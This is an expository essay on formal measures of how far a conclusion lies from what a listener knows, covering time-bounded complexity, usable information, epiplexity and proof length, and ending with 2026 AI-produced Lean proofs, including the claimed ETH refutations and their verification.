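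Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that the symmetry fails for Kt without any assumption. Goldberg and colleagues sketch his idea. Let x₁ be the first string of n bits, in alphabetical order, for which Kt is above n/2. Let x₂ be the first for which Kt is above n/2 even when x₁ is given. A short program can find x₁ by running every program of length j for 2^(n/2 − j) steps, for each j up to n/2, and then taking the first n-bit string that none of them printed. This takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Finding x₂ takes about as long again, but doubling the time adds only 1 to its logarithm.

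If n is 2,000, each string has a complexity of more than 1,000, but the pair has a complexity of only a little more than 1,000. Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026) proved in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* that symmetry of information also fails when the programs can use randomness.

### What is one bit worth?

The second search adds almost nothing to Kt, which looks wrong for an actual listener, who would take twice as long over two searches. The increase is small because Kt counts a doubling of the listener's work as one extra bit, so adding a bit to the message is worthwhile only if it at least halves that work.

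Every row in the table above has the same total, so by Kt the speaker has no reason to state the factor instead of leaving the listener to find it. For a batch of twenty numbers with factors of this size, Kt is much lower if the listener does the work. One program could find all twenty factors in at most 1.9 billion divisions, which adds 31 to its length, while stating the factors takes 560 bits.

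Hints also do poorly under Kt. For example, every prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 134. This follows from 67 being prime, so the hint is nearly worthless under plain conditional complexity. A listener who uses it needs 1,445,580 divisions, 67 times fewer than before. That saves about 6 bits under Kt, so the hint is worth sending only if it takes fewer than 6 bits to state. At roughly 1 bit per character, a 60-character hint would have to make the listener about 10¹⁸ times faster to justify its length.

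The rate makes sense for a different problem, in which a searcher has no speaker and must produce x unaided. The searcher runs all programs in parallel, giving each program of length ℓ a share 2^(−ℓ) of the available time. A program that needs t steps finishes after about 2^ℓ × t steps in total, so the fastest route to x takes about 2^Kt steps. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time the searcher needs, and each bit of the program doubles that time because the searcher has to guess it.

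A listener who has a speaker doesn't need to guess the bits. Taking in each one costs a more or less fixed amount of time, so a more natural total is

a × (length of p) + t,

where a is the number of steps the listener could carry out while one bit arrives. For a person with a pencil, a is far below 1 and the best message is the whole factor. For a computer that can do 10 million divisions while a slow typist enters one bit, the best message of the kind in the table is the first three digits, which leave about 17 million divisions.

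One number can combine message length and thinking time for a listener, but only if someone has measured that listener's value of *a*. For comparing different listeners, it is better to report length and time separately.

### Usable information

All the measures so far have the problem with the additive constant, because they concern a single conclusion and a theorist can always build one answer into the listener. Another approach is to average over many cases, which fits Aaronson's suggestion that knowing something often means having a method for a whole family of questions.

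Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, represent the listener by a set V of prediction rules. A rule f takes some evidence x and assigns a probability to each possible answer y. The listener's remaining uncertainty is the expected number of bits of surprise under the best rule in V:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

The V-information from X to Y is how much the evidence reduces that uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of a listener who sees no evidence. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

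Suppose the answer is a random prime of 28 binary digits and the evidence is its product with a larger random prime. There are about 7 million such primes, so the answer carries about 23 bits. A listener with unlimited time can get all 23 from the product, but one who cannot factor it gets almost none. If the speaker replaces the product with its factors, the V-information rises to 23 bits, although the Shannon information hasn't changed. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted text, which becomes usable once somebody decrypts it. An explanation that adds no new facts can therefore have positive value when measured by V-information, which is impossible under conditional complexity.

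One experiment used a neural network as V to predict one frame of a video of moving digits from another. The V-information fell as the frames got further apart, and an algorithm used it to recover the correct order of all 20 frames. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same Shannon information, so Shannon information could not be used to find the order. V-information still recovered it for frames fewer than 9 apart.

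In a fairness experiment, researchers trained representations of people's data to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of predictors, but other families could often still extract it. Information that one listener can't use may likewise be usable by another, so a speaker who is explaining something has to know which listener to model.

V-information is an average, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases. This version can be negative when the model would have done better to ignore the input, much as an explanation can leave a listener understanding less.

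The definition always uses the best rule in V and does not count the work of learning it. For a listener who has not yet learned how to read the evidence, that work may be most of the inferential distance.

### How much structure there is to learn

Finzi and colleagues count the rule as well. They look for the program P that runs within a time limit T and minimises

length of P + E[log 1/P(X)],

where P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the other term is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with limited time can learn, and the entropy is whatever still looks random to that observer.

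The output of a good pseudorandom generator shows how this differs from K^t. A speaker can convey the output briefly by sending the generator and its short seed, so K^t is small. The output looks like noise to an observer without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, such output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One rough method measures the area between the network's error curve during training and its final error level. A more rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The rough estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and can be used directly in training. The theoretical guarantees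 are much weaker than the estimates suggest. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues can prove only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n.

Some of their experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells where each cell's colour at the next step depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. The rules are all equally short, but their results differed greatly. Rule 15's output was easy to predict and had little of either quantity. Rule 30's output looked random, and the networks learned almost nothing from it. Rule 54's output had a lot of epiplexity, and the networks kept improving as they trained.

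In chess, epiplexity depended on the order of the data. One network read the moves of each game and then the final position, while another read the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second task was harder and gave higher epiplexity, provided the network had enough computing power. The network trained on it was also clearly better at the new task of judging which side had the advantage, but the two did equally well on chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure it measures is relevant to any particular task. This limits epiplexity as a measure of inferential distance, because it includes everything worth learning in a body of data, whether or not a given conclusion depends on it.

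The result on rule 54 bears more directly on what listeners need. A network with enough computing power could apply the rule step by step, so it had little else to learn. A network with less power did better by predicting the outcome directly, apparently by learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Epiplexity was higher for the network with less power, and it fell abruptly once there was enough power to simulate each step. A listener with less time may therefore need more concepts to reach the same conclusion.

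## Proof length in a shared formal system

Time-bounded measures include the time a listener spends finding things out. But if a speaker has already found an argument and writes it down, the listener only has to follow it. Finding a factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 by trial division takes 97 million divisions, but the written argument that the number is composite is a single multiplication. The length of the written argument is the formal measure closest to LessWrong's original definition of inferential distance as a number of inference steps.

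Let G be the set of statements that the listener accepts, and let S be a proof system that both parties accept. Then

d(G → c) = min { size of π : π is a proof of c from G in S },

where the size is the number of symbols. If c does not follow from G, no proof exists and the distance is infinite. The distance is not symmetric. A listener who accepts that n is a multiple of 4 is a line or two away from "n is even", but no proof leads back.

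A proof is a list of lines, and each line is an axiom, a member of G or a consequence of earlier lines by one of the rules. Take a proof of c₁ from G and write a proof of c₂ from G + c₁ underneath it. Wherever the second proof assumes c₁, that statement already stands higher up on the page, so the whole list is a proof of c₂ from G alone. Therefore

d(G → c₂) ≤ d(G → c₁) + d(G + c₁ → c₂),

with no error term. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, a handbook chapter, gives a close relative of this inequality for a proof of φ joined to a proof of "if φ then ψ".

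The inequality also implies that teaching the lemma c₁ first shortens the proof of c₂ by at most d(G → c₁), the length of c₁'s own proof. A separate lesson on the lemma therefore never lowers the total proof length for a single conclusion. Like the description of the log's format, it reduces the total only when later conclusions can use it too.

Two proofs of equal length can differ greatly in how much material must be kept available at once. Pudlak points out that a lecturer has to keep each lemma on the blackboard until its last use, and he treats the smallest blackboard on which a proof fits as the counterpart of computer memory.

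### What counts as a proof

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, gave the definition of a proof system that researchers still use. A tautology is a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" that is true for every setting of the variables. A proof system is a function f, computable in polynomial time, whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. Any string w with f(w) = A is a proof of A. For a textbook calculus, f checks every line of w and outputs the last one. If w contains a mistake, f outputs some fixed tautology instead, so a faulty proof never establishes anything false.

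The definition admits some inefficient systems. In one, a proof is a complete truth table, which has about 10¹⁵ rows for a formula with 50 variables. Cook and Reckhow asked whether any system has a proof of every tautology whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the tautology. They proved that such a system exists exactly when NP = coNP.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. "Is this formula a tautology?" belongs to coNP, because an assignment that makes the formula false certifies a "no". If every tautology had a short proof, those proofs would certify a "yes", and the question would also belong to NP. Every other question in coNP translates into a question about tautologies, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely,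 if the classes are equal, then tautologies have short certificates, and the procedure that checks them is a proof system.

Some propositional proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP, but nobody knows whether NP = coNP. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional system has such short proofs. If NP ≠ coNP, then in any system a speaker and a listener agree on, no polynomial in a tautology's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. The answer is known for first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". Pudlak notes that no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof there.

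### Three pigeons and two holes

The choice of system can matter enormously, even for a statement that a child would accept. Let p₁₂ stand for "pigeon 1 is in hole 2", and so on. *Math 267a* (2002), a set of lecture notes, writes out the pigeonhole principle for three pigeons and two holes: if every pigeon has a hole, then one of six possible collisions occurs. Denying the principle means asserting nine clauses, which are lists of variables or negated variables joined by "or":

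- p₁₁ ∨ p₁₂
- p₂₁ ∨ p₂₂
- p₃₁ ∨ p₃₂
- ¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₂₁
- ¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₃₁
- ¬p₂₁ ∨ ¬p₃₁
- ¬p₁₂ ∨ ¬p₂₂
- ¬p₁₂ ∨ ¬p₃₂
- ¬p₂₂ ∨ ¬p₃₂

Resolution, the system behind most software for solving such problems, has a single rule. From A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x it yields A ∨ B. A refutation shows that the clauses contradict each other by deriving the empty clause, which no assignment makes true. Ten steps are enough here:

1. ¬p₁₁ ∨ p₂₂, from the second and fourth clauses.
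2. ¬p₁₁ ∨ p₃₂, from the third and fifth clauses.
3. ¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₃₂, from step 1 and the last clause.
4. ¬p₁₁, from steps 2 and 3.
5. Four more steps (5 to 8) with the holes exchanged give ¬p₁₂.
6. The first clause and ¬p₁₁ give p₁₂ (step 9), which contradicts ¬p₁₂ (step 10).

A listener could check all ten steps without ever noticing that there are more pigeons than holes.

For n pigeons and n − 1 holes, the number of clauses grows modestly, to 3,630 for 20 pigeons, but the refutations grow much faster. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the length of the formula bounds the length of its shortest resolution proof. Krajíček, in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, calls Haken's bound exponential, while Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, credit him with a superpolynomial bound and later authors with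 exponential ones. The exponential bound rests on no unproved assumption. Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles*, showed that resolution still needs exponentially long proofs when there are, say, twice as many pigeons as holes.

Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that the proofs become short once the prover may introduce new variables by definition. The proofs use induction. Suppose that n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes with no sharing. If we remove the last pigeon and close the last hole, any pigeon in the closed hole can move to the hole that the last pigeon left. Now n − 1 pigeons fit into n − 2 holes with no sharing. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole with no sharing, which is impossible.

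To write this formally, the prover needs variables for where the pigeons sit after each move. With three pigeons the definitions are

q₁₁ ≡ p₁₁ ∨ (p₁₂ ∧ p₃₁) and q₂₁ ≡ p₂₁ ∨ (p₂₂ ∧ p₃₁).

In words, pigeon 1 ends up in hole 1 if it was there already, or if it was in hole 2 and pigeon 3 was in hole 1. The nine clauses imply q₁₁, q₂₁ and ¬q₁₁ ∨ ¬q₂₁, which is the same contradiction with one pigeon fewer.

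These definitions add no facts about pigeons, since anyone who knows the p's can work out the q's, but they keep the lines of the proof short. Cook and Reckhow note that without them each round triples the length of the formulas. For 20 pigeons there are 18 rounds, so a formula in the last round would contain about 387 million occurrences of variables. With definitions, every line has length proportional to n, and the whole proof has length of order n⁵ in their system. In *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) put Cook's proofs, which are in a version of resolution, at order n⁴. They also construct proofs of order n³ by hand in a related format.

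This example does not establish that definitions are indispensable. Resolution benefits so much from definitions because its lines can only be clauses, so it has no other way to handle compound formulas. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives polynomial-size proofs in ordinary textbook systems without definitions. Nobody knows whether definitions ever save more than a polynomial factor in those systems, although Pudlak conjectures that they do.

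Definitions shorten a proof's formulas but save hardly any lines. Cook and Reckhow prove that removing the definitions from a textbook proof adds only a fixed number of lines per definition. An argument informally described as "a hundred inferential steps" long can therefore contain huge formulas, unless the listener has a name for every complicated thing the steps mention.

### How lemmas shorten proofs

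Suppose a listener accepts two statements: P(0), and for every x, if P(x) then P(x + 1). The speaker wants to prove P(1,048,576). Applying the second statement 1,048,576 times takes more than two million lines, at two lines per application. But the speaker can use it twice to prove a lemma, that P(x) implies P(x + 2) for every x. Using this lemma twice proves that P(x) implies P(x + 4), and after twenty doublings P(x) implies P(x + 1,048,576). Each doubling takes about three lines, so the whole proof takes about sixty lines, plus routine arithmetic.

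Logicians call the rule for using a lemma the cut rule. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that anything provable with lemmas in his version of first-order logic is also provable without them. This is the cut-elimination theorem. Eliminating the cuts from the doubling proof returns it to two million lines.

Eliminating more elaborate lemmas lengthens proofs far more. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov proved that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds this growth. Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979) describes a series of formulas whose proofs with cuts grow only linearly with their position in the series. One of these formulas has a 253-line proof with cuts, but every resolution refutation of its negation has at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses. These bounds are also unconditional. In propositional logic, which lacks "for all" and "there exists", eliminating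 lemmas increases proof length at most exponentially.

Most of the saving seems to come from being able to state a well-chosen intermediate claim, rather than from being able to cite the same line twice. A proof in tree form has to derive a line again for every use, and the obvious way of converting an ordinary proof into a tree makes it exponentially larger. But Pudlak presents a theorem of Jan Krajíček that, in textbook systems for propositional logic, there is always a tree-form proof of the same result with at most polynomially more steps than the original.

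### Stronger systems and new axioms

George Boolos's "A Curious Inference" (1987) gives an example in which first-order lemmas are not enough to make the proof short. The first three premises define a function f that grows extremely fast. The other two are that D holds of 1, and that if D holds of a number, it holds of the next. The conclusion is that D holds of f(5, 5). The inference has the same form as the doubling example, but the target number is far larger. In a standard first-order system, the shortest derivation has at least as many symbols as the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below.

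Second-order logic also allows statements about sets of numbers, and a proof that uses them takes only a page or two. Let N be the smallest set that contains 1 and the successor of each of its members. The two premises about D imply that D holds of everything in N. The prover then shows that applying f to members of N always gives a member of N. So f(5, 5) is in N, and D holds of it, with no need to count up to it. *Boolos Curious Inference* breaks the argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL verified each one quickly.

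Kurt Gödel claimed in 1936 that moving to a higher-order system dramatically shortens some proofs. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of this claim for arithmetic, with length measured in lines. The speed-up is unbounded. There is an infinite set of theorems that can all be proved within some fixed number of lines in the higher-order system, but no fixed number is enough for all of them in the lower-order one.

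Adding an axiom can do as much. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that if a listener's theory T includes basic arithmetic, then any axiom α that T does not already prove will shorten some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. Pudlak gives the argument, which is short:

1. Suppose that some computable function f did bound the saving, so that every theorem of T with a proof of length m using α also has a proof of length at most f(m) without it.
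2. A statement φ follows from T together with "not α" exactly when T proves "α or φ".
3. With α as an axiom, "α or φ" takes only a couple of lines to prove.
4. So if T proves "α or φ" at all, it has a proof whose length we can bound in advance, and we can search through every proof up to that length.
5. This would be a general method for deciding what follows from T and "not α". No such method exists for a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic.

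All these theorems were already provable from what the listener accepted. This is consistent with the limit on lemmas, because that limit is the length of the added statement's proof, and α has no proof from T.

The theorems "α or φ" are artificial, and probably no one would want to explain them. Pudlak gives a less artificial example, the statement that no derivation of fewer than m symbols leads from the axioms of T to a contradiction. Proving this statement inside T takes at least m^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. For a listener who also accepts as an axiom that T is consistent, a proof takes about log m symbols. Many people who use a theory every day would probably accept that axiom if someone pointed it out.

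New vocabulary can shorten proofs even if it brings no new theorems about the old subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory, which adds classes to the usual theory of sets, proves nothing about sets that the usual theory could not, yet Pudlak cites it as a typical case of a large speed-up. LessWrong's later definition counts both the steps and the concepts that a listener lacks, and results like this one support doing so.

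### Is the distance arbitrary?

Orevkov's formula has a 253-line proof in one system, but any proof in another needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses. The distance d therefore arguably depends on the choice of system and has little to do with the listener.

The best reply concerns Frege systems, the usual textbook systems for propositional logic, which have a finite list of rules and can derive every logical consequence of their premises. Cook and Reckhow prove that if two Frege systems use the same connectives, every proof in one has a translation in the other with at most c times as many lines, where the constant c does not depend on the theorem. Each rule of the first system has a fixed derivation in the second, and the translation replaces every use of the rule with that derivation. If the longest such derivation has 12 lines, a 100-line proof becomes at most 1,200 lines. For systems with different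 connectives, Robert Reckhow proved that the increase in length is at most polynomial. The increase is also at most polynomial for natural deduction, which lets a prover make temporary assumptions.

For short conclusions, this is a better guarantee than the one for description length, where the additive constant could be as large as the whole difference between two listeners. Suppose one theorem takes 1,000 times as many lines to prove as another, and translating a proof between the two systems, in either direction, multiplies its length by at most 12. In the other system, the first theorem still takes at least about 7 times as many lines as the second.

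Frege systems can simulate one another with polynomial overhead, but this result does not extend to resolution, which is not a Frege system and can require exponentially longer proofs. Proof systems also have no known counterpart to the universal machine used to define description length. Krajíček says it is an open question whether some proof system simulates all others with polynomial overhead, and he considers it most likely that none does.

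He also mentions a result that makes the objection more manageable. A Frege system can simulate any proof system with polynomial overhead if it receives a suitable set of extra tautologies as axioms, and a machine can quickly recognise the members of this set. So a theorist can fix one textbook system and treat every further difference as a difference in G. The theorist must still decide which statements a given listener accepts without proof. A mathematician may accept in one line what a student needs a page for, and a distance ought to reflect that difference, but no theorem determines which statements belong in a given person's G.

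The number of steps in a proof is also related to the length of a conversation. Pudlak describes a game in which an adversary denies a theorem, and a prover asks yes-or-no questions until the answers contradict each other in an obvious way. Suppose the prover has a proof of a million lines. The prover asks whether the first 500,000 lines are all true. If the adversary says yes, the prover searches the second half, and otherwise the first. After halving the range about 20 times, the prover has found a line that the adversary rejects despite accepting every line before it, and a few more questions expose the contradiction. The number of rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps in the shortest proof. But a single question can be half a million lines long, so the game reduces the number of turns without reducing the amount of reading.

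### Short proofs that nobody can find

Everything above concerns the shortest proof that exists, but a speaker has to find that proof or one not much longer. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that, unless P = NP, no method can do this for resolution in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest refutation.

Their proof converts any formula F of a certain standard type into a second formula meaning roughly "F has a resolution refutation of length s". If some assignment makes F true, then F has no refutation, and the second formula has a short refutation based on that assignment. If every step of an alleged refutation of F were valid, the assignment would make some part of every line true. But the last line is the empty clause, which has no parts, so the alleged refutation must contain a mistake. If no assignment makes F true,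 every refutation of the second formula is exponentially long. Anyone who could find nearly shortest refutations could therefore tell which case holds, and so could solve every problem in NP.

If the second formula has size r, the short refutations are close to r lines long, while the long ones are at least about 2 to the power √r lines long. For a formula of size one million, that is about a million lines compared with at least about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

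In the first case, a speaker who has the assignment can immediately write a short explanation, while a speaker who has only the formula may have no feasible way to find one.

Unlike the bounds of Haken and Orevkov, this result depends on an unproved assumption, that P ≠ NP. The assumption is necessary, because if P = NP then finding short refutations is easy. An earlier result of the same kind, by Ian Mertz and colleagues, assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that solving such formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. If OpenAI and Anthropic's claimed refutation of that hypothesis is correct, the earlier result would rest on a false assumption, but Atserias and Müller's would be unaffected, since P ≠ NP could still be true.

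Proof search can be hard in the worst case and still succeed on many formulas that people care about. Restricting the form of the proofs also makes the search easier. If a resolution proof has to be a tree, it must derive a clause again each time it uses it. A search method can find such proofs in time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Atserias and Müller show that general resolution has no method that fast unless every problem in NP has one too. Reusing derived clauses can thus make the shortest resolution proof much shorter but also much harder to find.

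For textbook systems, the evidence of hardness comes from cryptography. Atserias and Müller report earlier results that no efficient method finds nearly shortest proofs in Frege systems if the Diffie–Hellman key exchange is secure, or in Frege systems with definitions if RSA is secure. Replacing these assumptions with P ≠ NP looks difficult. Atserias and Müller's own method works because a short refutation of the second formula shows that F is satisfiable, so once the refutation is given, deciding whether F is satisfiable takes no further work. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) shows that for Frege systems with definitions this decision is NP-complete, and so as hard as any problem in NP. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) extends the hardness to much weaker systems, in which formulas may nest "and" and "or" only to a small fixed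 depth. The basic version of the method therefore cannot settle the question for those systems, and it remains unknown whether finding short proofs in them is NP-hard for formulas written as clauses.

Boolos's inference suggests that the difficulty in practice lies in finding the right definitions. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) had Isabelle/HOL prove the inference automatically, but only after people had worked out and supplied one or two suitable definitions.

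## Proofs that machines have checked and people have not yet understood

Proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs line by line, let researchers measure proofs that people have written rather than the shortest possible ones. The usual measure is the *de Bruijn factor*, the size of a formal proof divided by the size of the informal text it formalises. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who designed one of the first proof checkers. In *The de Bruijn Factor* (2000), Freek Wiedijk compared several formalisations with their originals. He compressed the files first so that long names and blank space would hardly count, and found values of about 4.

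At that rate, a textbook leaves roughly three quarters of the formal proof for the reader to supply. The factor measures how much an informal text leaves out, but it also depends on the checker, because a formal proof can cite anything in the checker's library. The library corresponds to G, the statements the listener accepts. When the library grows, the factor falls, even though the textbook is no easier for a human to read.

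Recent ratios look much larger. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its model Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the paper has about 70 pages and the formal proof has about 73,000 lines in the proof assistant Lean. That is about 1,040 lines per page, or 23 formal lines for each printed line if a page holds 45. Wiedijk's figure uses compressed file sizes, so the two ratios are only loosely comparable.

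NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude had also formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles's original proof, with the companion paper he wrote with Richard Taylor, fills about 130 journal pages. The ratio is 100,000 lines per page, nearly a hundred times the figure for Valiant's conjecture. Most of the difference presumably comes from the literature that Wiles could cite and Claude had to formalise. The ratio doesn't depend on what the reader knows, although a number theorist who knows that literature is much closer to the theorem than a student who doesn't.

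Writing formal proofs has also become much faster. The mathematical consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a working week. Cook guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long. By that guess, formalising a 166-page paper by the AI company OpenAI would have taken 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI's model formalised and verified it in 17 hours, though hours on an unknown number of computers aren't directly comparable to hours of human work. Still, a speaker can now produce a complete formal proof long before anybody has worked out how to explain it.

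### Two hundred terabytes

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. They also proved that no such colouring exists when the range extends to 7,825 or beyond.

"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, and that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof that the first colouring is possible is a list of 7,824 colours, which takes less than a kilobyte. To prove the second impossible, Heule, Kullmann and Marek split the problem into about a million cases and had a computer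 refute each one. That proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, though anyone can regenerate it from a published certificate of 68 gigabytes, about 3,000 times smaller. The conditional complexity of a proof given the theorem is close to zero, as it is for every provable theorem, because a short program can search through all possible proofs until it finds one that works.

The proof constantly reuses intermediate results, so it has lemmas in the logician's sense. But each is only a statement like "17 is red, or 204 is blue, or 1,360 is red", which a person can't apply to another problem. Checking every line would not show someone why the limit is 7,824 rather than 9,000. There may be a two-page proof that nobody has found. The format lets the prover introduce definitions, which make proofs of the pigeonhole principle short, so the format isn't the obstacle. Nobody knows which definitions would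 help here, or whether any would.

### October 2026

Proofs that do contain an idea are more interesting. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, written the next day, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 major results among them, some with Lean proofs, and says that people had understood almost none of the arguments. One manuscript claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without an AI's help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule that out. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component achieved, it had to assemble the answer from claims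 scattered over the whole paper.

Twenty days later OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The problem at issue, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment makes a formula true when each of its clauses has at most three variables. In its original form, the hypothesis says that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

2^(cn) × L^O(1),

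where n is the number of variables and L is the length of the formula. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put the number of published lower bounds that rest on it in the hundreds, if not thousands.

OpenAI says that the model found the proof on 16 October and that the company verified it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co, a Colombian technology site. The claimed algorithm counts solutions exactly, rather than only deciding whether one exists, and does so in subexponential time and polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The only page count, 67, comes from *ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post of doubtful reliability. Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day, and both companies published prose and Lean versions.

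The complexity theorists Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to lead an independent examination of OpenAI's proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had helped to formulate the hypothesis, and Williams had long doubted it in public. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked for all the raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and to pay for a conference. The Tribune reports that the reviewers are unpaid volunteers. The day before the announcement, a mathematical advisory panel that OpenAI had set up recommended that AI companies stop choosing particular people for early access. The panel warned of unequal access, biased selection and companies borrowing the reputation of the people they choose.

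On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the matter as open, though other researchers had already begun to build on the result. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as false and ask what can replace it, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), from the same month, says only that the two companies "claim to refute" it.

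### Checking the proof

Lean's kernel, the small core of its checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Anyone who trusts the kernel can ignore how the proof was produced. The kernel could have a bug, as Lean has had before, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Anthropic ran its proof of Valiant's conjecture through a second, independently written checker.

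On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17.4 million lines of Lean long, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. By the next day, the organisation that develops Lean had run the code and declared "full confidence" in it.

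A listener who accepts the Riemann Hypothesis on this basis has better evidence than the one who tested the wine taster, because anybody can rerun the checker on the same file, whereas the coin tosses convinced only the person who had tossed them in secret. Running the checker still doesn't help the listener understand why the hypothesis is true. The de Bruijn factor can't be calculated here, because Alpöge published no full informal proof to compare with the formal one.

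### Checking the statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't confirm that this is the statement people care about. Anthropic's documentation for the Valiant proof warns readers about this and says that no human mathematician has checked the proof.

The difference is real for ETH, because the name covers more than one hypothesis. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) separates two. The original is refuted if, for each c > 0, some algorithm runs in time 2^(cn) × L^O(1). The algorithm can be different for each c, and nobody needs a method for producing them. The *uniform* hypothesis says that no single algorithm achieves an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Such an algorithm would refute both hypotheses, but a separate algorithm for each c would refute only the original.

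According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), Anthropic's construction runs in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

That is a single algorithm, so it refutes the uniform hypothesis too. Root.cz notes that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than its paper does, but the bound is still strong enough to refute ETH. OpenAI and Anthropic also published proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day, and the two proofs establish different theorems. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) on circuit size, while OpenAI's gives a weaker bound of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Either bound is enough to prove the conjecture.

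A listener can also misread a correct statement, for example by taking "3-SAT does not need exponential time" as good news for people with large formulas to solve. Ignoring the constant, Anthropic's exponent is n multiplied by log log n/√(log n). This multiplier falls extremely slowly, from 0.75 at n = 2⁶⁴ to 0.5 at n = 2²⁵⁶. *Lowered crossover points* estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing over the best earlier ones for general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

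Comparing a formal statement with the intended one takes far less reading than the proof does, because only the theorem and the definitions it uses matter. But the reader must know what the theorem was meant to state. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published result on the equations of fluid flow was narrower than OpenAI's announcement had suggested, a difference that a proof checker's kernel could not have detected.

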